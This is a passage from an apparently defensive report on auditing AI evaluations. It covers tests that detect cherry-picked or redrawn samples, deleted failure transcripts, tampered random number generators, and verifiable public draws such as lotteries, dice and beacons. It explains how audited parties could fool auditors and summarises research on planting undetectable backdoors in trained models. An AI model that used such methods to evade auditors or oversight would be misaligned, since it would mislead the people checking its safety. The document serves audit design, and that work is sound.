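The Wald test, which is different from Wald's sequential test, subtracts the full set's mean from the sample's mean and divides by the standard error. The easy-heavy sample has a mean difficulty of 2.0 instead of 2.5, which is 4.5 standard errors too low. The sample of extremes has the same mean as the full set, so the Wald test can't distinguish it from a fair draw.

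The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that items would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Questions in the easy-heavy sample would have to move up half a level on average. The maximum mean discrepancy in the table, the measure used earlier to compare completions, treats two questions as similar only if they have the same level. This makes the test equivalent to chi-square when the levels are equally common.

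The last two tests are most useful when the auditor wants to compare several features at once, such as a person's age, income and occupation. The auditor needs those features for every item in the full set, and the result depends on how the distance between items is measured. For images and text, distances between the raw data may be a poor measure, because two sentences can share few words but mean the same thing. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, suggest first converting such data into numerical representations that are close together when their meanings are similar.

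An auditor with access to the full set can find the limit for any of these tests by simulating honestly drawn samples of the same size, as with the chi-square test.

An auditor who runs several tests has to divide the allowed false-alarm rate among them. In an example from *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022), the auditor runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a Wald test on each of two samples, which come from different groups of people. To keep the overall rate at 5 percent, the auditor uses a limit of 1.25 percent for each of the four tests. When the samples were honest, this procedure raised false alarms between 3.8 and 5.0 percent of the time, depending on the dataset and model.

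However, it consistently failed to detect samples chosen to hide how much a model relied on a characteristic such as sex or race. The auditor had the model's outputs for the whole dataset but no other information about people outside the samples. Both tests could therefore compare only outputs, and the chosen samples had nearly the right distribution of outputs.

### When the subject counts match

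Suppose an evaluation plan calls for exactly 100 questions from each of the four subject pools, and the audited party supplies them. The chi-square statistic is 0, but only because the plan fixed the counts.

Suppose the party drew its sample only from the easier half of each pool. If its model answers 80 percent of the easier questions correctly and 40 percent of the harder ones, it would score 60 percent on the whole benchmark but about 80 percent on the sample. The ordinary standard error would be 2 points, so the reported score would look precise despite being about 20 points too high.

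The auditor uses a sample because they don't know the model's score on the full benchmark. If they knew it was 60 percent, they would see the problem at once, because a sample score of 80 percent is about eight standard errors too high.

Auditors can instead test the questions' difficulty, using other models' results on the whole benchmark. Suppose these results let the auditor assign questions to the easier or harder half with 70 percent accuracy. The auditor would label about 50 percent of the questions in a fair sample as easier, compared with about 70 percent if the party chose only from the easier half. A chi-square test could detect that difference with 80 percent power using about 50 questions.

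| Accuracy of the auditor's difficulty labels | "Easy" questions expected among the party's 400 | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 8 |
| 70% | 280 | 50 |
| 60% | 240 | 200 |
| 55% | 220 | 780 |

Even poor labels are therefore useful if the sample is large. They are less useful if the audited party chose questions that suit its own model in particular, since those questions may be no easier than the rest for other models. The auditor also has to get the labels from someone other than the audited party.

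The same problem exists for any feature left out of the comparison. A sample of transcripts might match the full set by date, language and product but omit the conversations in which users complained. Fukuchi and colleagues give the example of a company that balances its sample only by sex and decision. An auditor could still notice that the ages or postcodes look wrong, unless the company matched those too.

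### How much a chosen sample can hide

Lafargue and colleagues measured how much a manipulated sample could improve a fairness score before statistical tests detected the manipulation. They used the *disparate impact ratio*, the rate of favourable decisions in the less favoured group divided by the rate in the more favoured group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and rules often require at least 0.8.

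In their scenario, an auditor calculates the ratio from the sample alone. A supervisory authority, such as a regulator, can later get the full dataset and check whether the sample was representative. They trained a model on each of seven datasets and compared samples of 10 and 20 percent with the full test data. These samples had 500 and 1,000 people for the Adult dataset, which contains US census records, and 2,000 and 4,000 for the other datasets.

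The authority ran seven tests. Two used the Wasserstein distance, two used maximum mean discrepancy, two used the Kullback–Leibler divergence and one was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Some covered all the available features and others only the model's decisions and the protected characteristic, such as sex. The table gives the highest ratio that any sample reached without failing a test.

| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
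|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, older census data) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Larger samples helped on every dataset. On Adult, doubling the sample halved the undetected improvement, from 0.24 to 0.12. But on the income, travel time and bank fraud datasets, a dishonest party could still reach the usual threshold of 0.8 with a 20 percent sample.

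For income and travel time, the true ratio was already close to 0.8, so only a small change was necessary. Bank fraud is more worrying because its true ratio was only 0.35. The outcome occurs in about 1 percent of cases. If the model's positive decisions are equally rare, a sample of 2,000 contains only about 20 of them. Altering a few of these can change the ratio substantially while leaving the rest of the sample almost unchanged. An auditor should therefore plan the sample size around the number of rare cases as well as the total.

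Detection also depended on which tests were used. Samples designed to keep the Wasserstein distance small often failed the tests based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and on three datasets all of them did. Removing the two tests based on maximum mean discrepancy made little difference, except on the bank fraud dataset, where the highest undetected ratio for a 20 percent sample rose from 0.80 to 0.85.

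Lafargue and colleagues also tested the method that Fukuchi and colleagues had found difficult to detect. Of 10,000 samples from the Adult dataset, only five passed all seven tests, all of them 10 percent samples. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older method, which aims for complete equality rather than the largest improvement that would go unnoticed. Still, it shows that several tests together can easily detect a sample that one test would probably miss, and the proof by Fukuchi and colleagues covers only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

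The figures in the table may overstate how well an authority would do in practice. A sample counted as detected if it failed any of the seven tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If the tests were independent, about 30 percent of honest samples would fail at least one. The tests overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but an authority that wanted to accuse no more than 5 percent of honest parties would need stricter limits and would miss more dishonest samples. It could, for example, lower the false-alarm rate of each test to 0.7 percent.

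In another respect, the table overstates what a party could usually achieve with a single draw, because Lafargue and colleagues generated 100 samples for each setting and kept the best one that escaped detection.

They advise auditors to require large samples, combine tests that measure different things, limit the audited party's freedom to choose the sample, and keep the right to see the full dataset or request more samples. Even then, some manipulation may escape detection, especially if the party knows which tests the auditors will use.

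### When the full list is incomplete

All these comparisons assume that the full set is genuine. If the audited party supplies both the sample and the list it came from, it could remove unwelcome items from the list before drawing the sample. A random draw from what remains would pass every test.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts, 500 of which contain a serious failure, and deletes 200 of those 500. The failure rate falls from 5 percent to 3.1 percent (300 of the remaining 9,800). No test that compares the sample with the shortened list can reveal the deletion.

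Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the board that oversees audits of US public companies, notes that sampling recorded items can't reveal items the company never recorded. To find unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor might start from shipping documents and check that each shipment appears in the accounts.

An auditor could start from an independent record of requests, such as a cloud provider's logs, and look up each request in the developer's list of transcripts. If 2 percent of the transcripts are missing, as in the example, an auditor who picks 150 requests at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing transcript. Independent records may not exist for tests that a developer runs entirely on its own machines.

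Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* about platforms that give auditors a special interface to query a model. A platform could run a fair model behind that interface and a different one for its users. If the auditor has no other source and the answers satisfy the fairness rule, more queries to that interface won't reveal the difference.

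An auditor can check a platform's answers by comparing some of them with an independent source, such as what users see. The two sources don't have to match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they disagree when the platform is honest. In one experiment, the auditor inferred gender from names, correctly 94.2 percent of the time. With 127 cross-checks, these errors alone would cause about seven mismatches, so the auditor raised an alarm only if there were clearly more. This test detected manipulation 70 percent of the time, with a total budget of 750 queries.

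The auditor must estimate the normal error rate without the platform's help. If the platform can persuade the auditor that 15 percent of honest answers don't match, it can hide many false answers among the expected mismatches.

### Redrawing

A party can also bias the result in its favor without interfering with any individual draw. It can draw several random samples, test its model on each, and report only the best result.

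Suppose a model would score 60 percent on a large benchmark, and the party under audit draws 20 independent samples of 200 questions each and reports the best score. The standard error of each score is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4/200, or about 3.5 percentage points. The best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true score, so the party can expect to report about 66.5 percent.

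If an auditor later learns the true score, they can calculate the z-score, which is the number of standard errors between the true and reported scores. The usual 5 percent test rejects z-scores above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the party under audit drew 20 samples and reported only the best one, an average result would still pass.

| Samples drawn | Average gain from reporting the best | Average z-score | Chance that the best exceeds 1.96 |
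|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 1.16 | 12% |
| 20 | 6.5 points | 1.87 | 40% |
| 100 | 8.7 points | 2.51 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 11.2 points | 3.24 | Nearly 100% |

The gain grows slowly because very high scores are rare. Going from 20 samples to 1,000 takes 50 times as much work but adds less than 5 points. Laberge and colleagues found the same limitation in their fairness experiments, where redrawing did less to hide a model's bias than other ways of choosing the sample.

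Larger samples reduce the gain. With 800 questions instead of 200, the standard error halves, and the best of 20 samples gains only 3.2 points. A test with a limit of 1.96 also caps the gain a party can make without detection at 6.8 points with 200 questions and 3.4 with 800.

Tests of representativeness are of little use against redrawing. Suppose the model scores 75 percent in one subject pool and 55 percent in each of the other three, and the party submits the highest-scoring of 20 samples. That sample will tend to contain slightly more questions from the easy pool, but most of the variation in the score comes from which questions the party drew within each pool and how the model happened to answer them. The average chi-square statistic for the pool counts would rise only from 3.0 to about 3.1, so the test would reject the chosen sample hardly more often than a sample drawn only once.

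The auditor could draw 200 fresh questions and compare the two scores. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, this would detect that the party had chosen the best of 20 samples only about a third of the time, because the fresh score has its own sampling error. The fresh draw would still be useful because its score is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy, which the auditor could report instead.

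Repeated redrawing is easier to detect. If a party reports the best of 20 samples in each of four audits and the auditor later learns the true scores, the four z-scores add up to about 7.5 on average. Dividing by the square root of four gives a combined z-score of 3.7, which is strong evidence that something is wrong. The auditor couldn't tell from this score whether the party redrew the samples or chose easy questions.

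A team can redraw samples without intending to cheat. It might rerun an evaluation after a crash, try a few seeds while fixing the prompt, and keep the run that seems to have gone best. The auditor needs to know how many samples the team drew and what happened to the ones it didn't report. To rule out redrawing, a team can publicly commit to a single draw before anyone knows its result.

### What audit law requires

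On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. California and New York already had safety laws for these companies, but the Illinois law also makes developers hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The requirement starts on January 1, 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Auditors check whether a developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reporting, including whether it has kept to its own published framework, so they might want to sample test results, transcripts or internal records.

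The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no rules about sampling, including who chooses the sample, how large it must be or whether it must be representative. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and gives them access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Their reports must describe the methodology and the kind of information they reviewed.

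Auditors could use the right of access to ask for the full list of records and draw the sample themselves. But the developer may insist that they work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Auditors may then have to run their tests on site and agree beforehand on which results they can keep.

Financial auditing has sampling standards, though the Illinois law doesn't name any. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should choose a sample that they can expect to be representative, and every item should have an opportunity to be selected. The standard accepts both random selection and *haphazard* selection, in which the auditor picks items without following a deliberate pattern, so the selection probabilities don't have to be equal or even known. A chi-square test can show that a haphazard sample differs from the full set, but it can't determine whether the auditor followed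 the procedure, because haphazard selection has no null distribution.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives more detailed guidance for audits of very large online platforms and search engines. It gives auditors access to all the data they need. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the binding articles, state that auditors should aim for a representative sample and justify its size and the sampling method in their report. If a platform personalises what people see, auditors should, for example, sample from the different groups of users or justify the margin of error. The recitals also state that the platform shouldn't influence the auditor's choice of methods.

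These rules don't cover AI developers as such. For them, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors at least be able to query a system themselves, with generous limits on the number of requests. An auditor with that access can choose the test questions instead of relying on the developer's sample. Auditors would still need the developer's records to check past incidents or internal decisions, and the report recommends access to those too.

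## Tampered random number generators and what test suites miss

Auditors who draw the sample themselves still need random numbers, which usually come from software that someone else wrote. If they have to work on the developer's premises, the developer may also control the machine. A tampered random number generator could bias their draws, or let someone predict them, even if the auditors do everything right. Cryptographers have long faced the same problem, because anyone who can predict the numbers behind an encryption key can read the messages. They have developed standard tests for generators, which auditors can also use.

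### Fifteen tests for a stream of bits

The best-known test suite is SP 800-22, which Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) describe in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*. It applies 15 tests to a stream of zeros and ones. The null hypothesis is that the bits are independent fair coin tosses, and a stream fails a test if its p-value is below 1 percent. The table shows three of the tests on a 100-bit example from the manual.

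| Test | What it measures | Fair stream | Example | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Number of ones | About 50 | 42 | 0.11 |
| Runs | Number of unbroken blocks of identical bits | About 49, given 42 ones | 52 | 0.50 |
| Cumulative sums | Furthest distance from the start of a walk that steps up for each one and down for each zero | 28 or more about 1% of the time | 16 | 0.22 |

The frequency test is a chi-square test with two categories. It can't detect a stream that alternates between 0 and 1, but the runs test can, because 100 alternating bits contain 100 runs.

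The cumulative sums test detects imbalances that later cancel out. It keeps a running sum, adding 1 for each one and subtracting 1 for each zero. If ones make up 60 percent of the first 500 bits and 40 percent of the next 500, the stream has equal numbers of ones and zeros overall, and its roughly 480 runs are well within the normal range around the expected 500. But the running sum reaches about 100 midway, and a fair stream gets that far from zero only about 0.3 percent of the time.

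The example stream passes all three tests, but it is the start of π in binary, so anyone can calculate the next bit. An auditor can use these tests to check whether a stream looks like coin tosses, but not whether someone could have known it in advance.

Testers usually run the suite on many streams from a generator. With 1,000 streams, a sound generator passes each test about 990 times, give or take 3, and the usual requirement is at least 980 passes.

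NIST (2022) announced in April of that year that it would revise its SP 800-22 test suite to explicitly reject using it to approve cryptographic generators, but it had not started on a draft. PQShield (2022), a cryptography company, complained around the same time that vendors were still presenting results from such suites as their only evidence. *Testing the Tests*, which lists wrong constants, faulty examples and software bugs in SP 800-22, describes the revision as ongoing.

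### Alarms that run all the time

Many computers get their seeds from physical noise, such as fluctuations in a circuit. The hardware can fail at any time, so NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (SP 800-90B) requires tests that run continuously. The tests in SP 800-22 don't work for this purpose because raw noise is rarely an even mix of independent zeros and ones, so a healthy source would fail them.

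One of the continuous tests, the *repetition count test*, raises an alarm when the same result comes up too many times in a row. The limit is

*C* = 1 + (−log₂ *α*)/*H*, rounded up

Here *α* is the false-alarm rate and *H* is the *min-entropy*, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely result. In a fair draw from four subject pools, each pool has probability 1/4, so *H* is 2. NIST's example uses a false-alarm rate of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, which gives a limit of 1 + 20/2, or 11. The first draw can be anything, and each of the next ten matches it with probability 1/4, so all ten match with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or 2⁻²⁰.

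This test takes very little computation, and by the 11th question it would catch a shuffler that always puts the correct answer under A. It is of little use against smaller faults. If the pools have the running example's shares of 33, 24, 22 and 21 percent, the first run of 11 identical draws takes about 280,000 draws on average, compared with about 1.4 million for fair draws.

SP 800-90B also has an *adaptive proportion test*, which takes one result and counts how often it appears in a window of 512 draws. With four equally likely results, the expected count is about 129, and the test raises an alarm at 177. It would take about 6,000 draws on average to detect the pool with 33 percent. The restarted likelihood ratio described earlier would need at most about 880 if the tester had named that pool in advance, even with a threshold that guarantees an average of at least 1.4 million draws between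 false alarms.

NIST acknowledges that the repetition count test detects "only catastrophic failures". NIST (2023) explains in a presentation on health tests that a very low false-alarm rate leaves a test with little power. Such a low rate is reasonable for hardware that produces millions of bits a second, but an evaluation that makes a few hundred draws can accept a higher rate in exchange for a more sensitive test.

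### Inflated robustness certificates

To find out how well the tests detect deliberate tampering, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson altered NumPy's default generator, PCG64, and used it to certify an image classifier (*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, 2023).

The certificates came from *randomised smoothing*, which protects against small changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the classifier's most common answer. If that answer appears often enough, no change smaller than a certain size, called the *certified radius*, can alter it. With two classes, the radius is the noise's standard deviation multiplied by Φ⁻¹(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the most common answer and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. At the standard deviation of 0.25 used in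 this study, the radius is 0.32 if *p* is 0.90. If tampered noise makes *p* look like 0.99, the calculated radius rises to 0.58, though the classifier is no more robust.

Dahiya and colleagues tested 12 altered versions of the generator on 500 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. They also ran SP 800-22 on 1,000 streams of a million bits from each version. A normality test, which checks whether numbers follow a bell curve, was run on 5,000 finished noise values. The table shows the version that inflated the radius most and the two mildest hard-to-detect versions.

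| Generator | Largest increase in a radius | Images with a radius at least 1.5 times too large | Streams that passed the frequency test | p-value of normality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | – | 991 of 1,000 | 0.20 |
| Strongest | 81 times | 28% | 0 of 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Mild | 18 times | 9% | 299 of 1,000 | 0.000002 |
| Mildest | 6 times | 7% | 309 of 1,000 | 0.045 |

The 81-fold increase is less serious than it sounds because the original radius for that image must have been less than 0.01, given that the method can't certify a radius above about 0.8 with 10,000 noisy copies. The tests also caught this version easily. The milder versions are more worrying because they were much harder to detect and still inflated some certificates several times over. Even a certificate that is 1.5 times too large can be dangerous. In an earlier study that Dahiya and colleagues cite, attackers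 who could make changes up to 1.5 times the certified radius succeeded 17 percent of the time, and those who could make changes up to twice the radius succeeded 53 percent of the time.

The frequency, runs and cumulative sums tests all detected both mild versions in streams of a million bits, but the pass rates dropped clearly only in streams longer than about 100,000 bits. The manual recommends a minimum of 100 bits for these tests.

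As with subject pools, a small bias takes many draws to detect. A generator would have a pass rate of about 300 in 1,000 if its share of ones were off by 0.15 percentage points. A single test needs about 1.2 million bits to detect that bias with 80 percent power. At 100 bits, it would reject the tampered generator hardly more often than a sound one. Certifying one image used about 31 million noise values, so even a slight distortion could affect the result.

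In a single sample, the mildest version had a p-value of 0.045 on the normality test, which is below the usual 5 percent limit but above the 1 percent limit that NIST's suite uses. When Dahiya and colleagues repeated each of six normality tests 1,000 times, all six detected this version, three of them with only 100 values per test.

Two of the results also raise doubts about the tests themselves. One of the six normality tests rejected the unaltered generator once the samples reached 100,000 values. In the SP 800-22 results, the Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, failed nearly every test, including the frequency test in all 1,000 streams. The cause is probably a mistake in the setup, because the Mersenne Twister's output is very evenly distributed. NumPy's version produces 32 bits at a time, and storing each result as a 64-bit number would fill half the stream with zeros and cause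 this pattern of failures. A tester who gets such a result should first check how the software wrote the bits to the file.

### Testing the finished numbers

One group of altered generators was the easiest to detect in the raw bits but the hardest to detect in the finished noise. Others were easier to detect in the noise. Dahiya and colleagues therefore recommend testing both, especially the distribution that the application needs.

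In an evaluation, the finished numbers are the questions drawn, the positions of the correct answers or the tokens chosen. The earlier script that favours 56 of 100 questions would pass any test of its random bytes. A chi-square test on the questions would find the bias whether the fault lay in the script or the generator.

Developers of machine-learning software seldom run such tests. Prabhu and colleagues surveyed 13 frameworks and libraries and found that most checked only that the same seed gave the same numbers and that values fell within the expected range. A tampered generator can easily pass both checks. JAX Privacy was one of the few to test a distribution, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on its bell-curve noise. PyTorch had a chi-square test, but only for a module that none of its machine-learning functions used.

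The survey also found wide differences in how the software chooses generators and seeds:

| Software | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors, Philox on graphics chips | The operating system's random source, or the clock on 32-bit Windows |
| TensorFlow | Philox | The operating system's random source |
| NumPy | PCG64 | The operating system's random source |
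| JAX | ThreeFry | None; the user must supply one |
| TensorFlow Federated, for its privacy noise | TensorFlow's | The clock |

None of these generators is cryptographically secure, so a good seed alone doesn't make their output safe from prediction. A clock seed makes prediction easier. If the clock is read to the microsecond, an outsider who knows to within ten seconds when a server started has only about 10 million possible seeds to try.

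Prabhu and colleagues built a tool called RNGGuard to fix such problems without changing the frameworks. In static mode, it replaces badly seeded generators with better ones and uses a cryptographic generator where privacy depends on the randomness. In dynamic mode, it also tests the random numbers as the program produces them.

RNGGuard's static mode raised the time for one pass through a small image model's training data from 15 to 22 seconds, and its dynamic mode raised it to 132. With *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training to hide individual records, static mode added 16.5 percent to the time and dynamic mode added 650 percent. A separate version tested numbers on another processor thread. Testing every number this way raised the time for private training from 55 to 571 seconds. Letting training continue during the tests reduced this to 374 seconds, and testing only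 every tenth sequence reduced it to 108.

The tests in dynamic mode are also weak, because each one uses only 100 numbers. They caught an attack that replaced a bell curve with a uniform distribution, but they would detect the running example's pool shares only about 14 percent of the time. Each test has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so 10,000 tests on a sound generator would give about 100 false warnings. An e-process that accumulates evidence across samples would reduce both problems. Computing time matters much less in an evaluation, where a computer can test all 400 draws in a fraction of a second.

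### Generators that pass every test

The tampering described so far leaves some trace in the numbers that more data or a better test could reveal, but tampering with a cryptographic generator can leave no trace that anyone can feasibly find.

By definition, no efficient test can tell a cryptographic generator's output from true randomness without the seed. A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. The chi-square test, the 15 tests in SP 800-22 and the e-processes described earlier are all efficient, so if one of them could reliably reject the output, it would have broken the generator. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, since a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. In practice, people rely on ciphers that have survived many years of attempts to break them.

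A cryptographic generator's output is not unpredictable to someone who knows the seed. If the audited party supplies the auditor's generator and secretly keeps a copy of the seed, it can work out which 400 questions the auditor will draw and train its model on the answers. The pool counts, question order and difficulty will all look random, because an honest draw could have produced them.

If the party took the seed from the clock, an auditor could try all 10 million candidate seeds and see whether one reproduces the draw. A secret 128-bit seed has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is too many to try.

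Prabhu and colleagues ran into this limit with DeltaSiege, a tool that looks for violations of differential privacy. When the software under test had its floating-point safeguards on, DeltaSiege found violations in 36 of 60 runs with a cryptographic generator and 32 of 60 with a predictable one. The tool detected other flaws but couldn't show which generator the software was using.

Dual_EC_DRBG is the best-known generator suspected of having a back door. As Dahiya and colleagues recount, the US National Security Agency (NSA) pushed for its inclusion in a standard in the early 2000s. Researchers were raising doubts by 2005, but the security company RSA still made the generator the default in a widely used software library. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed how a back door could work. The standard included two constants, and whoever chose them could have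 kept a secret number that linked them. With that number and about 32 bytes of output, that person could work out the generator's internal state and predict all later output.

In 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents that described an NSA programme to weaken encryption standards. NIST later removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its recommendations. Its *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025) began another revision of the standard that once contained the algorithm.

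Critics had also found a slight bias in the generator's output, but measuring this separate flaw would not have revealed the secret number. Reading the source code would not have helped either, since the constants were public and only their origin was in doubt.

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir extended this kind of argument to trained models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In one of their constructions, a dishonest company trains a model on the correct data with the correct algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. The numbers follow a bell curve except along one secret direction. The company can change the model's answer by shifting an input slightly in that direction. An auditor with the complete model and its training data has no efficient way to tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one.

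This result applies to models that use *random Fourier features*, a method that draws one layer's weights at random and trains only the next layer. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve *continuous learning with errors*, which amounts to finding a secret direction in noisy data. Cryptographers have good reason to believe this, because such an algorithm would let quantum computers solve lattice problems that are widely thought to be hard. The result doesn't show that someone could hide a back door in a large language model the same way. Another construction in the paper works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, though its back door is undetectable only to auditors who can query the model but not see its weights.

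Auditors who know the seed can run a clean copy of the generator from it and compare the numbers, which is simpler than statistical testing. This would have exposed the altered versions of PCG64 almost immediately, including the mildest. It would not reveal that the audited party knew the seed beforehand or had tried many seeds and kept the best. To prevent both, the seed has to come from somewhere the party can't predict or control, such as a public source of randomness.

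## Drawing samples so that outsiders can recompute them

Auditors can arrange a draw that nobody can manipulate and that anyone can repeat to find exactly which items belong in the sample. They then don't need to judge whether the sample looks random.

Such a draw has four steps:

1. The party that holds the items numbers them and publishes a commitment to the list. It also announces the sample size, the rule for choosing the sample and the future random value that the rule will use.
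2. Everyone waits for that value, which must come from a source that neither the party nor the auditor controls.
3. Anyone can put the value into the rule and get the numbers of the selected items.
4. The party reveals those items, and the auditor checks them against the commitment.

If the list isn't secret, the party can publish it. A developer with secret test questions can publish their hashes instead. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, called its *hash*. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files that share a hash. The published hashes serve as a *commitment*, a published value that fixes the data without revealing it. When the developer later reveals question 17, anyone can hash it and check whether the result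 matches the hash published for that question.

*In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, advises election officials to generate the seed for an audit only after all the results are irrevocably fixed. Otherwise, someone who learns the seed and can still change the results can cheat wherever the auditors won't look.

### Lottery numbers and dice

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, picks ten voting members of its nominating committee at random from a pool of volunteers. The method comes from *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (RFC 3797; Eastlake, 2004). The organisers publish a numbered list of volunteers and name several future lottery draws. They then hash the winning numbers to get the picks and publish the whole calculation.

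On July 8, 2026, IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) declared the volunteer list final and named four lotteries. A week later, IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 9/10 Volunteers* (2026) gave the winning numbers, the hashes and the picks. Dividing the first hash, read as a number, by the 168 volunteers leaves a remainder of 20. Adding 1 gives volunteer 21, as announced. For the second pick, the program hashes the lottery numbers again with a counter attached and divides the new hash by 167, because one volunteer has left the pool.

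If someone had removed a name after publication, the first hash would have selected the 45th person on the shortened list. An organiser who could edit the list after the lotteries could try different changes until the result suited them. Eastlake therefore recommends leaving people whose eligibility is in doubt on the list and skipping them if they are selected. In 2025 volunteers could contest the list until July 7. After complaints about the timing, IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) moved all the lottery draws to later dates.

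The rule must also leave no room for interpretation. Brandão (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, notes that a publicly auditable draw needs both public randomness and a precisely specified deterministic process. For example, Eastlake's method sorts each lottery's numbers before hashing them because some outlets report them in the order drawn and others from smallest to largest.

Election officials often use dice to help choose which ballots to audit. In a *risk-limiting audit*, people read a random sample of paper ballots and compare them with the reported result. If the sample doesn't support that result strongly enough, they read more, up to a full hand count. Colorado has held these audits in every election since 2017, according to its Secretary of State. Under the office's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), counties upload lists of their ballots, with hashes, on the tenth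 day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have a seed of at least 20 digits. A generator based on SHA-256 turns the seed into a list of ballots. The office's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) also invited people to watch the rolls online.

Texas began its first mandatory risk-limiting audit in November 2026 by rolling 20 ten-sided dice. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that 16 states use the method. The dice only choose which ballots to read, and the evidence comes from reading them. One critic still objected that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a full hand count.

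Dice can be weighted or swapped, and Calandrino and colleagues point out that testing them beforehand doesn't prove that officials rolled the same ones. A weighted die does much less damage when it produces a seed than when it picks ballots directly. Even if one face came up half the time, the most likely 20-digit seed would have a probability of only about one in a million. Someone who could control every roll by sleight of hand could still choose the seed. To prevent this, Calandrino and colleagues suggest that several people roll their own dice in private and bring the results in sealed envelopes. A computer combines the results, and the seed is unpredictable if even one person was honest. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so nobody has to trust the computer.

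The seed needs many digits because a small seed gives an attacker an advantage (Rescorla, 2009, *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*). A seed rolled with two ten-sided dice allows only 100 different samples. Suppose a party wants to hide 10 bad items in a list of 1,000, from which the auditor will draw 100. On average, about 35 of the 100 possible samples would miss every bad item. By trying a million different orders for the list before publishing it, the party could expect to find one where about 58 samples miss them all. A 20-digit seed has far too many possible values for this to help.

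### Randomness beacons

Lotteries and public meetings are too slow for frequent audits. A *randomness beacon* publishes unpredictable random values on a fixed schedule. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a service that releases 512 random bits about once a minute. The cryptographer Ron Rivest helped inspire it by suggesting that public randomness could help audit voting machines. NIST signs and time-stamps each value and links it to the previous one with a hash, so changing an old value would break the chain.

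The beacon protects both sides of an audit. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an inspector who tests a random sample of products. A manufacturer who could predict the sample could fake every product outside it, and a dishonest inspector who could control the sample could find too many or too few faults.

Users still have to trust that the beacon's operator didn't know or choose the value in advance. They can reduce this risk by combining several beacons. In a design Kelsey and colleagues propose, each beacon commits to its next random value one round before releasing it. No operator can then adjust its value after seeing the others, so the combination is sound if at least one operator is honest.

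### NoCherry

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, November 2026) describes NoCherry, a protocol that uses a beacon to sample private data. It takes random values from drand, a network that produces one every three seconds. A minimum number of the network's members must cooperate to publish a value, and each round has only one valid value. A smaller group therefore cannot predict the value or replace it with one it prefers.

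Suppose a developer has 1,000 secret test questions and an auditor wants to inspect 100. The developer hashes each question, adds a *salt* (32 secret random bytes) and hashes the result again. The salt prevents outsiders from confirming a guessed question by hashing it and looking for a match in the published list. The developer signs the list of salted hashes, along with the number of questions, the share to reveal, a name for the audit and the current beacon round.

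The developer then sends this commitment to several servers run by independent organisations. Each server records the arrival time and signs a receipt, but does not receive the questions. If the developer signed during round 5,000, the value from round 5,002 determines the sample. A server must reject any commitment that arrives later than one second before that round. This gives the developer between 2 and 5 seconds to reach all the servers.

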